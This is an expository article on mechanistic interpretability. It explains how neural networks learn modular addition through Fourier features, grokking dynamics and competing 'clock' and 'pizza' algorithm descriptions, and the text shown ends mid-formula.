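# Which mathematics is needed to read the algorithms neural networks learn

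## What it means to read an algorithm out of a network

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find the procedure those weights implement. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

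Researchers who read algorithms out of networks often find procedures that are correct but odd. The best-known case is addition. In January 2022, a team at OpenAI reported training small networks to add in clock arithmetic, where totals wrap around as hours do. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?*, the team gave the network worked examples but never the rule, yet when they projected its internal numbers onto a plane, the inputs formed a circle. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed a similar network for a clock with 113 hours and found that it added using sines and cosines, although nobody had programmed any trigonometry into it. To understand why a network would learn this method, and how anyone could establish that from the weights, readers need to know something about the parts of a network.

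### The parts of a small transformer

The 113-hour network is a transformer, the design behind large language models, with only one layer. It receives three symbols, or tokens: two numbers and an equals sign. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a 1 in that number's place and 0 everywhere else. This format doesn't encode digits or size, so 57 is no closer to 58 than to 3. The network has to learn anything it uses about the order of the hours during training.

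An embedding matrix turns each label into 128 numbers. These are the initial values of the token's residual stream, a running total that every later part of the network reads from and adds to.

Attention moves information from one token's stream to another's. An attention head at the equals sign computes a score for each token, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and adds up information from the tokens' streams in those proportions. Separate matrices determine which tokens a head draws from and what it copies from them, a distinction that Elhage and colleagues emphasise. The stream at the equals sign starts with no information about either number and contains information about both after four heads have added their outputs.

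Next comes the MLP (multilayer perceptron), here a bank of 512 neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream, adds a constant, and applies the ReLU function, which replaces a negative result with zero and leaves a positive one alone. A second matrix carries the results back into the stream. With $x$ for the stream and the constants left out,

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad \text{logits} = W_U\,x_{\text{new}}.$$

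The unembedding matrix $W_U$ produces 113 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the highest score wins.

Trigonometric addition requires multiplying quantities together. Weighted sums alone cannot do this, but ReLUs can approximate it. For any $u$ and $v$, $|u+v| - |u-v|$ has the same sign as $uv$, and its magnitude is twice the smaller of $|u|$ and $|v|$. Since $|z| = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$, four neurons can make a crude multiplier, and a larger number can make a good one.

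### Changing the basis

Take the vector $(4, -2, 4)$. Its entries give the amounts of the vector along three perpendicular directions, and the choice of those directions, the basis, is up to whoever writes the vector down. Three other perpendicular directions of length 1 are $(2,-1,2)/3$, $(2,2,-1)/3$ and $(-1,2,2)/3$. To get the amount along a direction, multiply entry by entry and add:

- $(8 + 2 + 8)/3 = 6$
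- $(8 - 4 - 4)/3 = 0$
- $(-4 - 4 + 8)/3 = 0$

In the new basis the same vector reads $(6, 0, 0)$. The vector has not changed, only its description.

Simplifying one vector by changing basis proves very little, because any nonzero vector has a single nonzero entry in a basis that includes its direction. A change of basis becomes evidence when it simplifies a whole matrix and the analyst chose the basis for reasons independent of the weights.

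Transformers allow many such choices. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the network's behaviour, so the stream's 128 numbers need not mean anything individually. But Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that individual coordinates in real transformers do carry special significance. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. The MLP's neurons can't be rotated freely either, because the ReLU acts on each one separately and a rotation would change the output.

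### Clock faces and waves

Addition modulo 12 is addition on an ordinary clock: 11 + 2 = 1. Put hour $x$ on a circle at an angle of $30x$ degrees and record its position by the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding hours is now adding angles, and school trigonometry gives the position of the sum from the positions of the parts:

$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B, \qquad \sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B.$$

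For 8 + 7, the angles are 240° and 210°, and the positions are $(-0.5, -0.87)$ and $(-0.87, -0.5)$. The formulas give a cosine of $0.43 - 0.43 = 0$ and a sine of $0.75 + 0.25 = 1$. The point $(0, 1)$ is at 90°, which is 3 o'clock, the correct answer.

The hours can also travel round the circle faster. At 150° per hour they complete five cycles in twelve hours, a wave of frequency 5 with a period of 2.4 hours. Its cosine, hour by hour from 0 to 11, is

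$$1,\ -0.87,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ -0.5,\ 0.87,\ -1,\ 0.87,\ -0.5,\ 0,\ 0.5,\ -0.87.$$

The list above is a single steady wave, though few readers would spot it. The discrete Fourier transform finds the wave by a change of basis. Any list of twelve numbers is a weighted sum of twelve fixed waves: a constant, a cosine and a sine at each frequency from 1 to 5, and a wave that alternates between +1 and −1. Multiplying the list entry by entry with the frequency-5 cosine and adding the products gives 6. Doing the same with any of the other eleven waves gives 0.

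What recommends these waves for addition in particular is a small lemma that the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves in one line. Write $\chi_k(x) = e^{2\pi i k x/n}$, which packs the cosine and sine at frequency $k$ into one complex number. Then

$$\chi_k(x + c) = \chi_k(c)\,\chi_k(x).$$

Adding $c$ hours shifts each wave by a fixed angle and does not mix frequencies. A table of every sum on a 113-hour clock has 12,769 entries, but a network can represent them all with the same few waves.

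However, the waves have to fit the operation. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113, a task for which earlier analysts had reported a dense spectrum with every frequency present. Nguyen relabeled the numbers by their exponents, which turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 13, for example, the powers of 2 run through all the numbers from 1 to 12, so each number has an exponent between 0 and 11. Since $6 = 2^5$ and $10 = 2^{10}$, multiplying 6 by 10 means adding 5 and 10 on a 12-hour clock, which gives 3, and $2^3 = 8$ is the remainder when 60 is divided by 13. When Nguyen sorted the embedding by exponent before taking the Fourier transform, four frequencies stood out, whereas none had in the ordinary order. The number of MLP neurons with more than 85% of their energy at a single frequency rose from 0 to 496 out of 512. The result is persuasive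 because the weights were unchanged and the new order came from the task rather than from the weights. It held for ten different primes, though the mechanism appeared in only about 80% of repeated training runs at 113.

### What comes cheap to a network

People add numbers one column at a time, from right to left, carrying digits and applying a rule to a couple of symbols at each step. This suits someone who has a small working memory but can write down intermediate results and take many steps. A one-layer transformer has only one round of attention and one round of ReLU per answer, and it can't write down intermediate results, but it can compute hundreds of weighted sums in parallel within each round. When its inputs are one-hot labels, it also has no digits to carry.

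A network can rotate a point easily, because a rotation is a small matrix product. Rotation also needs no extra rule for wrapping around, like the one people use on a clock (past 12, subtract 12), because turning by 450° ends in the same position as turning by 90°. Nanda told Quanta Magazine that the method makes good sense for something "built out of linear algebra", however weird it looks to people.

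Parallel votes also take little computation. In the 8 + 7 example, let every candidate hour score the cosine of its angular distance from the computed point. The right answer, 3, scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, close enough for noise to change the result. Now add a second score from the frequency-5 wave. The right answer scores 1 again, for a total of 2. The neighbours score −0.87, which brings their totals to 0, and the best wrong answers, 1 and 5, reach only 1. The right answer therefore stands out more clearly in the sum than with either wave alone. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes each neuron in a trained network as casting a vote biased by its own frequency and phase, with the biases largely cancelling when there are enough varied neurons.

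A procedure is machine-natural if a network built from matrix products and simple nonlinear functions can carry it out with little computation, whether or not people would think of it. It can use familiar mathematics in a surprising way, such as telling the time with the addition formulas for sines and cosines, which are taught in school.

### Task, algorithm, implementation

A claim about how a network adds can be true at one level of description and false at another. The usual three levels come from the vision scientist David Marr, and *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies them to networks. The computational level is the task, meaning what gets computed and why. Here the task is to find the remainder of $a + b$ after division by 12. The algorithm is the procedure, which could be rotation, counting forward hour by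 hour, or looking the answer up in a table of 144 entries. The implementation is the particular weights and the hardware that multiplies them.

Researchers who interpret small networks usually know the task, because they set it, and they know the weights exactly, but they don't know the algorithm. More precise weights will not reveal it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, observe that one could write out a language model in full as a giant composite function and still have no explanation of what it does in a given case. Matching the network's outputs is not enough to identify the algorithm either, since a lookup table and a rotation give the same answers to all 144 sums. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore ask that the intermediate steps of an explanation match the network's activations layer by layer, a condition they call explanatory faithfulness.

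Neural networks blur the boundary between algorithm and implementation, as *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) concedes. Suppose two networks both do modular addition by rotation, one with frequencies 1 and 5 and the other with 2 and 3, and each approximates the products with a different arrangement of ReLUs. Whether they run the same algorithm depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. Some published disagreements are about where to draw it. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that researchers who counted several algorithms for modular addition were comparing circuits, and that a single, more abstract algorithm covers them all.

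A related mistake is to assume that a network implements the rules that define its task. A network that adds correctly, for example, need not contain anything like a carry. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that, for both human and artificial minds, a system of symbols and rules can correctly describe the problem while the underlying mechanism only approximates that system, by quite different means.

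### Three positions on the mathematics

Reading an algorithm out of a network means compressing the network into a short description. The 113-hour network has more than 200,000 weights, but its algorithm can be described as "rotate, combine, compare" plus a short list of frequencies. Descriptions this short have to be written in terms of mathematical primitives, which are reusable ideas such as the Fourier transform. Researchers disagree about how many primitives interpreters will need.

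One position is that the library of mathematical tools has to keep growing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every explanation depends on concepts the interpreter already has. The multiplication network is a fair example, because analysts using the ordinary Fourier transform saw a dense representation and missed its structure. If each new kind of task has structure that no earlier tool reveals, interpreters will have to keep learning or inventing mathematics.

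Nguyen draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same network. The tool was still a Fourier transform, and Nguyen's view is that the principle should extend to any algebraic task once the analyst identifies the right group, which is roughly a set whose elements combine reversibly, as hours on a clock do under addition. A small set of ideas would then cover most cases. Theory gives this view some support. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) gives one Fourier description of modular addition, the bitwise XOR of computer logic and every other finite group in which the order of combination does not matter. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) finds that networks that combine a whole sequence of elements learn the same sort of features. All of this evidence comes from tasks that are algebraic by construction. Mikhail Belkin, who studies the theory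 of neural networks, called modular arithmetic "a drop in the ocean" in an interview with Quanta Magazine.

The most pessimistic position is that some learned computations have no short description in any mathematics. For *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, Wolfram built minimal learning systems out of discrete rules and improved them by random mutation. They reached their goals, mostly through complicated behaviour that happened to work, even where he could construct a simple solution by hand. He expects pockets of order inside trained networks but no general account of them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, also doubts that people will fully understand such systems. Its *Competing with sampling* allows for explanations as large as the network itself, which an algorithm would read instead of a person. In *AlgZoo*, a collection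 of tiny networks that ARC released in January 2026, the largest network its researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They can explain several neurons in a 432-parameter network trained to find the second-largest of ten numbers, but not yet the whole network. This doesn't show that no short description exists, and ARC's standard for full understanding is much stricter than that of most interpretability researchers, because the explanation must account for how accurate the network is, including its errors.

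## Finding the right basis: modular addition worked in full

The strongest case for short descriptions is the 113-hour network, which a change of basis reduces to a formula with five frequencies. Neel Nanda found the formula in an independent research project. He described it first in an online write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, and then tested it further with coauthors in the paper by Nanda and colleagues. Anyone reading a similar network can follow the same steps:

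1. Run the network on every possible input.
2. Plot each activation as a grid, with $a$ along one side and $b$ along the other.
3. Look for patterns that repeat.
4. Take Fourier transforms of the embeddings, the neurons and the logits.
5. Keep the few frequencies that carry most of the weight.
6. Write down an algorithm that uses only those frequencies.
7. Remove parts of the network and check that its performance changes as the algorithm predicts.

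The first step requires listing every input, which is possible only for small tasks. Addition on a 113-hour clock has 12,769 inputs, one for each pair of hours, but a language model has too many possible inputs to list.

### Plotting every input

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. By the end it answered nearly all the unseen pairs correctly, so it had to contain something more general than a table of memorised answers.

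If we colour a 113-by-113 grid by how strongly a neuron responds to each input pair $(a, b)$, the pattern repeats. The first neuron's activation goes through 42 cycles as $a$ runs through its 113 values, and another 42 as $b$ does. The weights of one attention head repeat in the same way, with 35 cycles. The one-hot inputs could not have supplied this regularity, so it must have come from training.

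Such a grid is one long vector, so an analyst can change its basis too. The two-dimensional Fourier transform describes the grid as a sum of simpler grids, each of which is a wave in $a$ multiplied by a wave in $b$. Nanda's write-up gives the result for the first neuron. With $c_a$ and $s_a$ for the cosine and sine of hour $a$ at frequency 42, and $c_b$ and $s_b$ for those of hour $b$, its activation is roughly

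$$109 - 39(c_a + c_b) - 76(s_a + s_b) - 10\,c_a c_b + 38\,s_a s_b + 36(c_a s_b + s_a c_b).$$

These nine terms explain more than 90% of the neuron's variance (how much its activation varies across all the inputs). Any grid can be described in this basis, but most need thousands of terms. The discovery was that this one needs so few, all with the same frequency. For 433 of the layer's 512 neurons, a formula of this kind with a single frequency explains over 85% of the variance.

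The embedding matrix is sparse as well, with appreciable weight on only six of the 56 possible frequencies. The later parts of the network make significant use of five of those, so examining the embedding alone would give one too many. Nanda and colleagues call these five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) the key frequencies.

### From waves to a formula

The neuron's formula includes products such as $c_a c_b$ and $s_a s_b$, which appear in the addition formulas for sines and cosines. To see whether the network combines them correctly, Nanda and colleagues multiplied the two matrices between the neurons and the logits into one matrix with 113 rows and 512 columns. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent input directions that affect its output, and a matrix of this shape can have a rank as high as 113. This one has a rank of roughly 10, with one cosine and one sine direction for each key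 frequency. An approximation built from those ten directions differs from the true matrix by less than 0.55% of its size.

Each direction is a recipe for adding up the neurons. The recipe for the frequency-14 cosine gives

$$44.6\cos A\cos B - 43.6\sin A\sin B,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the angles of the two hours at that frequency. With equal coefficients this would be exactly a multiple of $\cos(A+B)$. The other nine directions come out much the same, and in all ten a single cosine or sine of $A+B$ explains between 93% and 98% of the variance.

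Nanda and colleagues could now write down the whole procedure, which they call Fourier multiplication. For each key frequency $k$, let $w_k = 2\pi k/113$.

1. The embedding turns $a$ and $b$ into the cosines and sines of $w_k a$ and $w_k b$.
2. The attention and MLP layers turn these into the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$, though later researchers revised the account of what the first layer contributes.
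3. The output weights turn those into $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ for every candidate answer $c$.
4. The network adds the results for the different frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The prediction for the logits is therefore

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_{k} \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

with one adjustable number $\alpha_k$ per frequency. Over all pairs and all candidate answers the network produces about 1.4 million logits, and these five numbers explain 95% of their variance. Nanda and colleagues then replaced the logits with the formula and measured the loss on unseen pairs. The loss is a penalty that approaches zero as the network puts more probability on the right answers. It fell from $2.4\times10^{-7}$ to $4.7\times10^{-8}$, so the part of the logits outside the formula had been doing slight harm.

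The lower loss is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sum of these cosines with positive coefficients peaks at the right answer no matter how the network works. The 95% figure is more persuasive, because five numbers were not guaranteed to reproduce so many logits.

### Why one frequency is not enough

In exact arithmetic, one frequency would be enough. Since 113 is prime, $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ equals 1 only for the right answer, whichever frequency the network uses. But some wrong answers score almost as high. Frequency 14 nearly repeats every 8 places, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of 113. An answer 8 places off therefore scores $\cos(2\pi/113)$, about 0.998, and a little noise could make it score higher than the right answer.

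Adding other frequencies separates the answers, as it did on the 12-hour clock, because they nearly repeat at other distances. With equal weights, the scores are:

| Answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 places off | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 16 places off | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

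Frequency 42 is three times 14, so it also nearly repeats after 8 places and hardly helps rule out the answer 8 places off. Frequencies 35 and 52 provide most of the separation from that answer. The highest-scoring wrong answers are now those 16 places off in either direction, and the margin has grown from less than 0.002 to about 2.4.

### Removing frequencies

An ablation removes part of a network to test what that part contributes. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the key frequencies from the logits, the loss rose sharply. Removing any one of the other 51 frequencies did no harm, and removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%.

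They also edited the neurons' output directly. Keeping only its components along the ten directions that the output weights use cut the loss in half. Removing those components instead raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability. Replacing the 433 single-frequency neurons with their wave formulas raised the loss by only 3%. Unlike the formula for the logits, these edits leave the rest of the network in place, so they test whether it still works with the simplified parts.

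Four more training runs, each from different random starting weights, produced the same algorithm with three or four key frequencies. One run used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. So 14 and 35 are not special, and an interpreter has to find the key frequencies again for each network.

The method also works on a recurrent network, which reads its tokens one at a time and updates a fixed-size memory, called the hidden state, after each. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, trained one on the same 113-hour task. It had no attention and no ReLU, yet it used six frequencies throughout, and its embedding and output matrices each needed twelve directions, two per frequency, for perfect accuracy. Along the output directions, the final hidden state matched cosines and sines of the summed angle with errors of 0.3% to 1.7%. The matrix that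 carries the hidden state from one step to the next needed 32 directions, more than two per frequency.

Rangamani's ablations also show that accuracy can miss the effect of removing a frequency. Removing any single frequency left accuracy at 99.4% or higher. Removing them cumulatively left it at 100% after two, 87.3% after three, 28.3% after four, and 0.885%, which is chance, after all six. An interpreter who removed one frequency and looked only at accuracy would conclude that the network didn't use it. Loss is more sensitive because it rises when the correct answer's margin shrinks, even if the network still chooses that answer.

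### How ReLU neurons multiply waves

Nanda and colleagues showed that the neurons' outputs contain products of waves but did not explain how the ReLUs produce them. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how for a simplified transformer whose attention always weights the two numbers equally.

Write $A$, $B$ and $C$ for the angles of $a$, $b$ and the candidate answer $c$ at one frequency. In this design, up to scale, a neuron receives the waves of both numbers shifted by its own phase $\varphi$ and computes

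$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(A+\varphi) + \cos(B+\varphi)\big).$$

A standard identity turns the sum inside into a product:

$$\cos(A+\varphi) + \cos(B+\varphi) = 2\cos\tfrac{A-B}{2}\,\cos\!\big(\tfrac{A+B}{2}+\varphi\big).$$

The first factor is the same for every neuron in the group. The second contains the average of the two angles, and the network needs their sum, which is twice the average. So the remaining job is to double an angle, and cutting off the negative half of a wave does this. The clipped wave is no longer a pure cosine. Its Fourier series is

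$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\theta) = \tfrac{1}{\pi} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos\theta + \tfrac{2}{3\pi}\cos 2\theta - \cdots$$

With $\theta = \frac{A+B}{2}+\varphi$, the third term contains $\cos(A+B+2\varphi)$, which has the angle the network wants. To pick it out, give each neuron an output weight of $\cos(C+2\varphi)$ for answer $c$ and add up neurons at many phases. Over a full circle of phases, the product of two waves of different frequencies averages to zero, so only the third term survives. If the shared factor $2\cos\frac{A-B}{2}$ is negative, $\theta$ shifts by half a turn, which leaves the doubled angle unchanged. In the limit of infinitely many neurons the sum becomes an integral:

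$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(A+\varphi)+\cos(B+\varphi)\big)\cos(C+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\,\Big|2\cos\tfrac{A-B}{2}\Big|\cos(A+B-C).$$

Eight neurons are enough to show this for 8 + 7 on a 12-hour clock. The inputs are at 240° and 210°, and the neurons have phases spaced 45° apart, from 0° to 315°. The neurons at 90°, 135° and 180° output 1.37, 1.93 and 1.37, and the other five output zero. For the answer 3, at 90°, the output weights of those three neurons are 0, 1 and 0, which gives a total of 1.93. For the answer 2, at 60°, the weights are −0.5, 0.87 and 0.5, which gives 1.67. The answer 9, directly opposite 3, gets −1.93. Each answer's score is proportional to the cosine of its angular distance from 3, although the network never multiplies the two inputs together. With only eight phases, the match is less exact for most other sums, and trained networks use dozens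 of neurons per frequency.

Yip and colleagues found this arrangement in a transformer trained to add modulo 59. Each neuron's output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase, and the phases were spread roughly evenly around the circle. They describe the layer as performing numerical integration, which estimates the area under a curve by adding up the areas of rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, with a height that depends on the input and a width that depends on the size of the neuron's weights. When they checked every input, the total area of the rectangles differed from the true integral by 3% to 5% of the integral's average size.

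They also derived a guarantee from the weights without checking the inputs one by one, an approach known as compact proofs. The slope of the curve never exceeds 2, which limits the error of a rectangle of a given width, whatever the input. Adding up these limits and allowing for imperfectly doubled phases bounds the total error at 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. This is below the 100% error of guessing zero every time, so the explanation is informative. But the bound is more than ten times the actual error, because the proof assumes the worst for each rectangle and can't account for errors that cancel. The guarantee covers the integral, not the network's final accuracy.

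Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 trained networks, and the account describes most of them well, but not all. In 100 of the networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Within those 100, the errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

The integral also predicts that every neuron in the group receives zero when $a$ and $b$ are on opposite sides of the circle, as 8 and 2 are on a 12-hour clock, because their waves cancel. No two hours are exactly opposite on a clock with an odd number of hours, but some pairs come close, and the signal for those should be faint. In the 59-hour network, the logits depended on the difference between $a$ and $b$ much less than this predicts. A formula without the weakening factor explained 98% of their variance, and one with it explained 86%. Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a second, smaller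 wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency, which strengthens the right answer where the main wave's signal is faint. This matters for the distinction researchers later drew between "clock" and "pizza" versions of the algorithm.

The Fourier transform showed which waves entered and left this layer, but explaining how the layer turned the input waves into the output waves also required numerical integration.

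### Why the neurons need different phases and frequencies

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, published in February 2026, works out how much variety the neurons need. Its main example is a network for a 23-hour clock with 512 neurons and no attention. To make the mathematics exact, the analysis replaces the ReLU with squaring. One neuron's contribution to answer $c$ is then proportional to

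$$\cos^2\!\tfrac{A-B}{2}\,\Big[\cos(A+B-C) + 2\cos(C+2\varphi) + \cos(A+B+C+4\varphi)\Big].$$

Only the first term in the brackets favours the right answer. The other two are the biases in the neuron's vote. Both depend on the neuron's phase, so they cancel when summed over a group of neurons that share a frequency and have evenly spread phases. In the trained network, the phases were nearly evenly spread.

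Spreading the phases does not remove the factor in front of the brackets, which depends on the difference between the inputs. Multiplying it into the useful term gives

$$\tfrac12\cos(A+B-C) + \tfrac14\cos(2A-C) + \tfrac14\cos(2B-C).$$

If the neurons cover all 11 frequencies of the 23-hour clock equally, summing each of these cosines over the frequencies gives a spike at one answer and a constant everywhere else. The tallest spike is at $a+b$, and there are spikes half as high at $2a$ and $2b$. For 3 + 5, the tallest spike is at 8 and the smaller ones are at 6 and 10. Larger weights widen the gap between them, which brings the probability of 8 close to 1.

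Squaring can also replace the ReLU in the trained network. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the researchers swapped the ReLU for squaring or the absolute value after training, but fell to about 4%, roughly chance, when they swapped it for a cube or removed it. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2, and the x/2 terms cancel out when the phases are evenly spread. The algorithm therefore requires a function that treats positive and negative inputs partly alike, as many functions do.

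The same work explains why different runs settle on different frequencies. A neuron's starting weights are random, so they contain a bit of every frequency. Early in training, each frequency grows almost independently of the others. It grows faster if it starts larger and if its output phase is close to twice its input phase. Growth also speeds up as a frequency gets larger, so a small early lead usually decides which frequency dominates the neuron. The researchers compare this to a lottery and prove a version of the result for squaring neurons with small starting weights.

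Edelman, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Where Do Features Come From?*, use margin to explain why training favours waves. Margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one. Training with a light penalty on large weights tends towards a solution with the greatest margin for a given total size of weights. They prove that, in a wide enough network of squaring neurons, every such solution for modular addition consists of pure cosines, with one frequency per neuron and an output phase equal to the sum of the two input phases.

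Their theorem also requires every frequency to appear in the network. The 23-hour network meets this condition, but the 113-hour transformer uses only 5 of 56 frequencies, and Rangamani's recurrent network uses only 6. Rangamani lists the cause of this sparseness as an open problem. The theory explains why the Fourier basis is the right one better than it explains why many networks use so few of its frequencies.

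The shape of the waves depends on the type of neuron. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained ReLU networks without attention on addition modulo 97 and found input weights close to square waves, which jump between a high and a low value instead of curving smoothly. Swaroop then built networks by hand to test whether square waves were an advantage. With 128 ReLU neurons, square input waves gave 80% accuracy and cosines gave 75%, but with neurons that square their input, cosines were slightly better. A Fourier transform finds the main frequency of either kind of wave, but an interpreter who assumed smooth waves would misdescribe the ReLU networks' weights.

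### What the waves revealed about grokking

When the OpenAI team trained networks on clock arithmetic in 2022, some answered all their training examples correctly while staying near chance on new ones, then rapidly improved on the new ones much later. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. The network trained on a 113-hour clock also showed it. That network had memorised its training pairs after about 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training data, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000.

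Once Nanda and colleagues knew what the finished algorithm looked like, they could check whether the network had discovered trigonometry as suddenly as its accuracy curve suggests. They measured how well copies of the network saved during training did when they kept only the key frequencies in the logits. They also measured how well each copy did on its training examples when they removed only those frequencies. Memorised answers should not depend much on any particular frequency, so the second measurement shows how far the network still relies on memory.

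The measurements divide training into three phases. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorises and does not use the key frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, ordinary training and test losses barely move, but removing the key frequencies does more and more damage, so the network is gradually switching to the Fourier method. Accuracy jumps only in the last phase, up to epoch 14,000, when the network removes the memorised solution that had been interfering with the new one. Nanda and colleagues attribute this removal to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking every weight and so favours solutions that need less total weight. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, their networks did not grok.

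In his write-up, Nanda speculates that the network memorises first because each part of the Fourier method is of little use until the others are in place, so training strengthens the parts only weakly at first. Memorising does not depend on parts developing together in this way.

These measurements require the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read from the finished network, and they do not predict when the jump will come. So an interpreter could not use them to watch for an unknown ability in a network that is still training.

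*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* also finds three stages in its 23-hour network, but divides them differently, into one of memorising and two of generalising. The network first learned pairs that appeared in the training data in both orders, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, while its accuracy on training pairs that appeared in only one order dropped to zero. It learned those later. Weight decay again removes the unwanted frequencies. The total size of the weights kept growing during the first generalising stage, but in the 113-hour network it fell while the Fourier method was forming. The two networks differ in design, clock size and share of data used for training, so the order of events may depend on the set-up.

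Swaroop found traces of the method even in networks that never grokked. In one experiment, 30% of the training labels were wrong, and the final networks got only 0.40% of unseen sums right. Swaroop extracted each neuron's main frequency and phases, then replaced its weights with clean waves of the same frequency and phases, using square waves for the input and cosines for the output. Average accuracy rose to 95.8%, so most of the information needed for the Fourier method was already in the weights. But Swaroop chose the wave shapes knowing what form a working solution takes, so the repaired networks do not show that the originals used the method to produce their answers.

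## Choosing among rival descriptions of one network

In 2023, researchers began to disagree about what networks trained on modular addition do with the waves they use, even when they agreed on which waves those were. The disagreement matters for universality, the hypothesis that networks trained on the same task arrive at the same solution. Work on one network would then carry over to the next, but if the hypothesis fails for networks this small, interpreters of large models may have to start afresh each time.

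### Adding angles or averaging points

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained transformers to add on a 59-hour clock. Some of the transformers learned their attention, as the 113-hour network did. In others, the researchers fixed the attention to weight the two numbers equally. In the two networks they studied most closely, one of each design, the hours lay on circles, one for each key frequency. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two networks used these circles differently.

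On their account, the network with learned attention ran the "clock" algorithm, which adds the angles of the two points. This algorithm, also called Fourier multiplication, needs products such as $\cos A\cos B$. Attention can compute them because a head multiplies what it copies from one token by a weight that can depend on the other.

Fixed attention can only add the two points together. Zhong and colleagues proposed that the second network ran a "pizza" algorithm, which averages the points and gets the answer from the midpoint's position. On a 12-hour clock, 8 and 7 add up to 3. They are at 240° and 210°, so their midpoint is in the direction 225°. The midpoint of 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, is in the opposite direction, 45°, so both midpoints are on one line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 3 has its midpoint on that line, and every other answer has its own line. The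 regions around the lines look like slices of pizza.

With $w = 2\pi k/n$ for frequency $k$, the midpoint is

$$\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big).$$

The network still has to double the angle, and absolute values, which ReLUs compute easily, are enough for that, since $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. The two algorithms therefore give answer $c$ these scores:

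$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, the same weakening factor that appeared in Yip and colleagues' integral. It is zero for opposite hours. The midpoint of 8 and 2 and the midpoint of 9 and 3 are both at the centre, although the sums are 10 and 12.

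Zhong and colleagues found that extra circles at twice the frequency partly compensated for this. On a 12-hour clock, the doubled circle puts both 8 and 2 at 120°. Half a turn from there is 300°, which is 10 o'clock on the original circle. Early in training, removing the extra circles cut accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%, but by the end the network hardly depended on them.

### Telling the two apart

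Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to sort networks automatically. One of them, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score $Q_{abc}$ responds to small changes in the two embeddings $E_a$ and $E_b$. It is the cosine similarity between the gradients $\partial Q_{abc}/\partial E_a$ and $\partial Q_{abc}/\partial E_b$, averaged over a sample of triples $(a, b, c)$. If a network begins by averaging the embeddings, the same small change to either one has the same effect, so the measure is close to 1. It was 0.99 for the network with fixed attention and 0.33 for the one with learned attention.

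The other measurement, distance irrelevance, uses only the score $L_{a,b}$ that the network gives to the correct answer for each pair:

$$q = \frac{\text{average over gaps } d \text{ of } \operatorname{std}(L_{a,\,a+d})}{\operatorname{std}(L)}.$$

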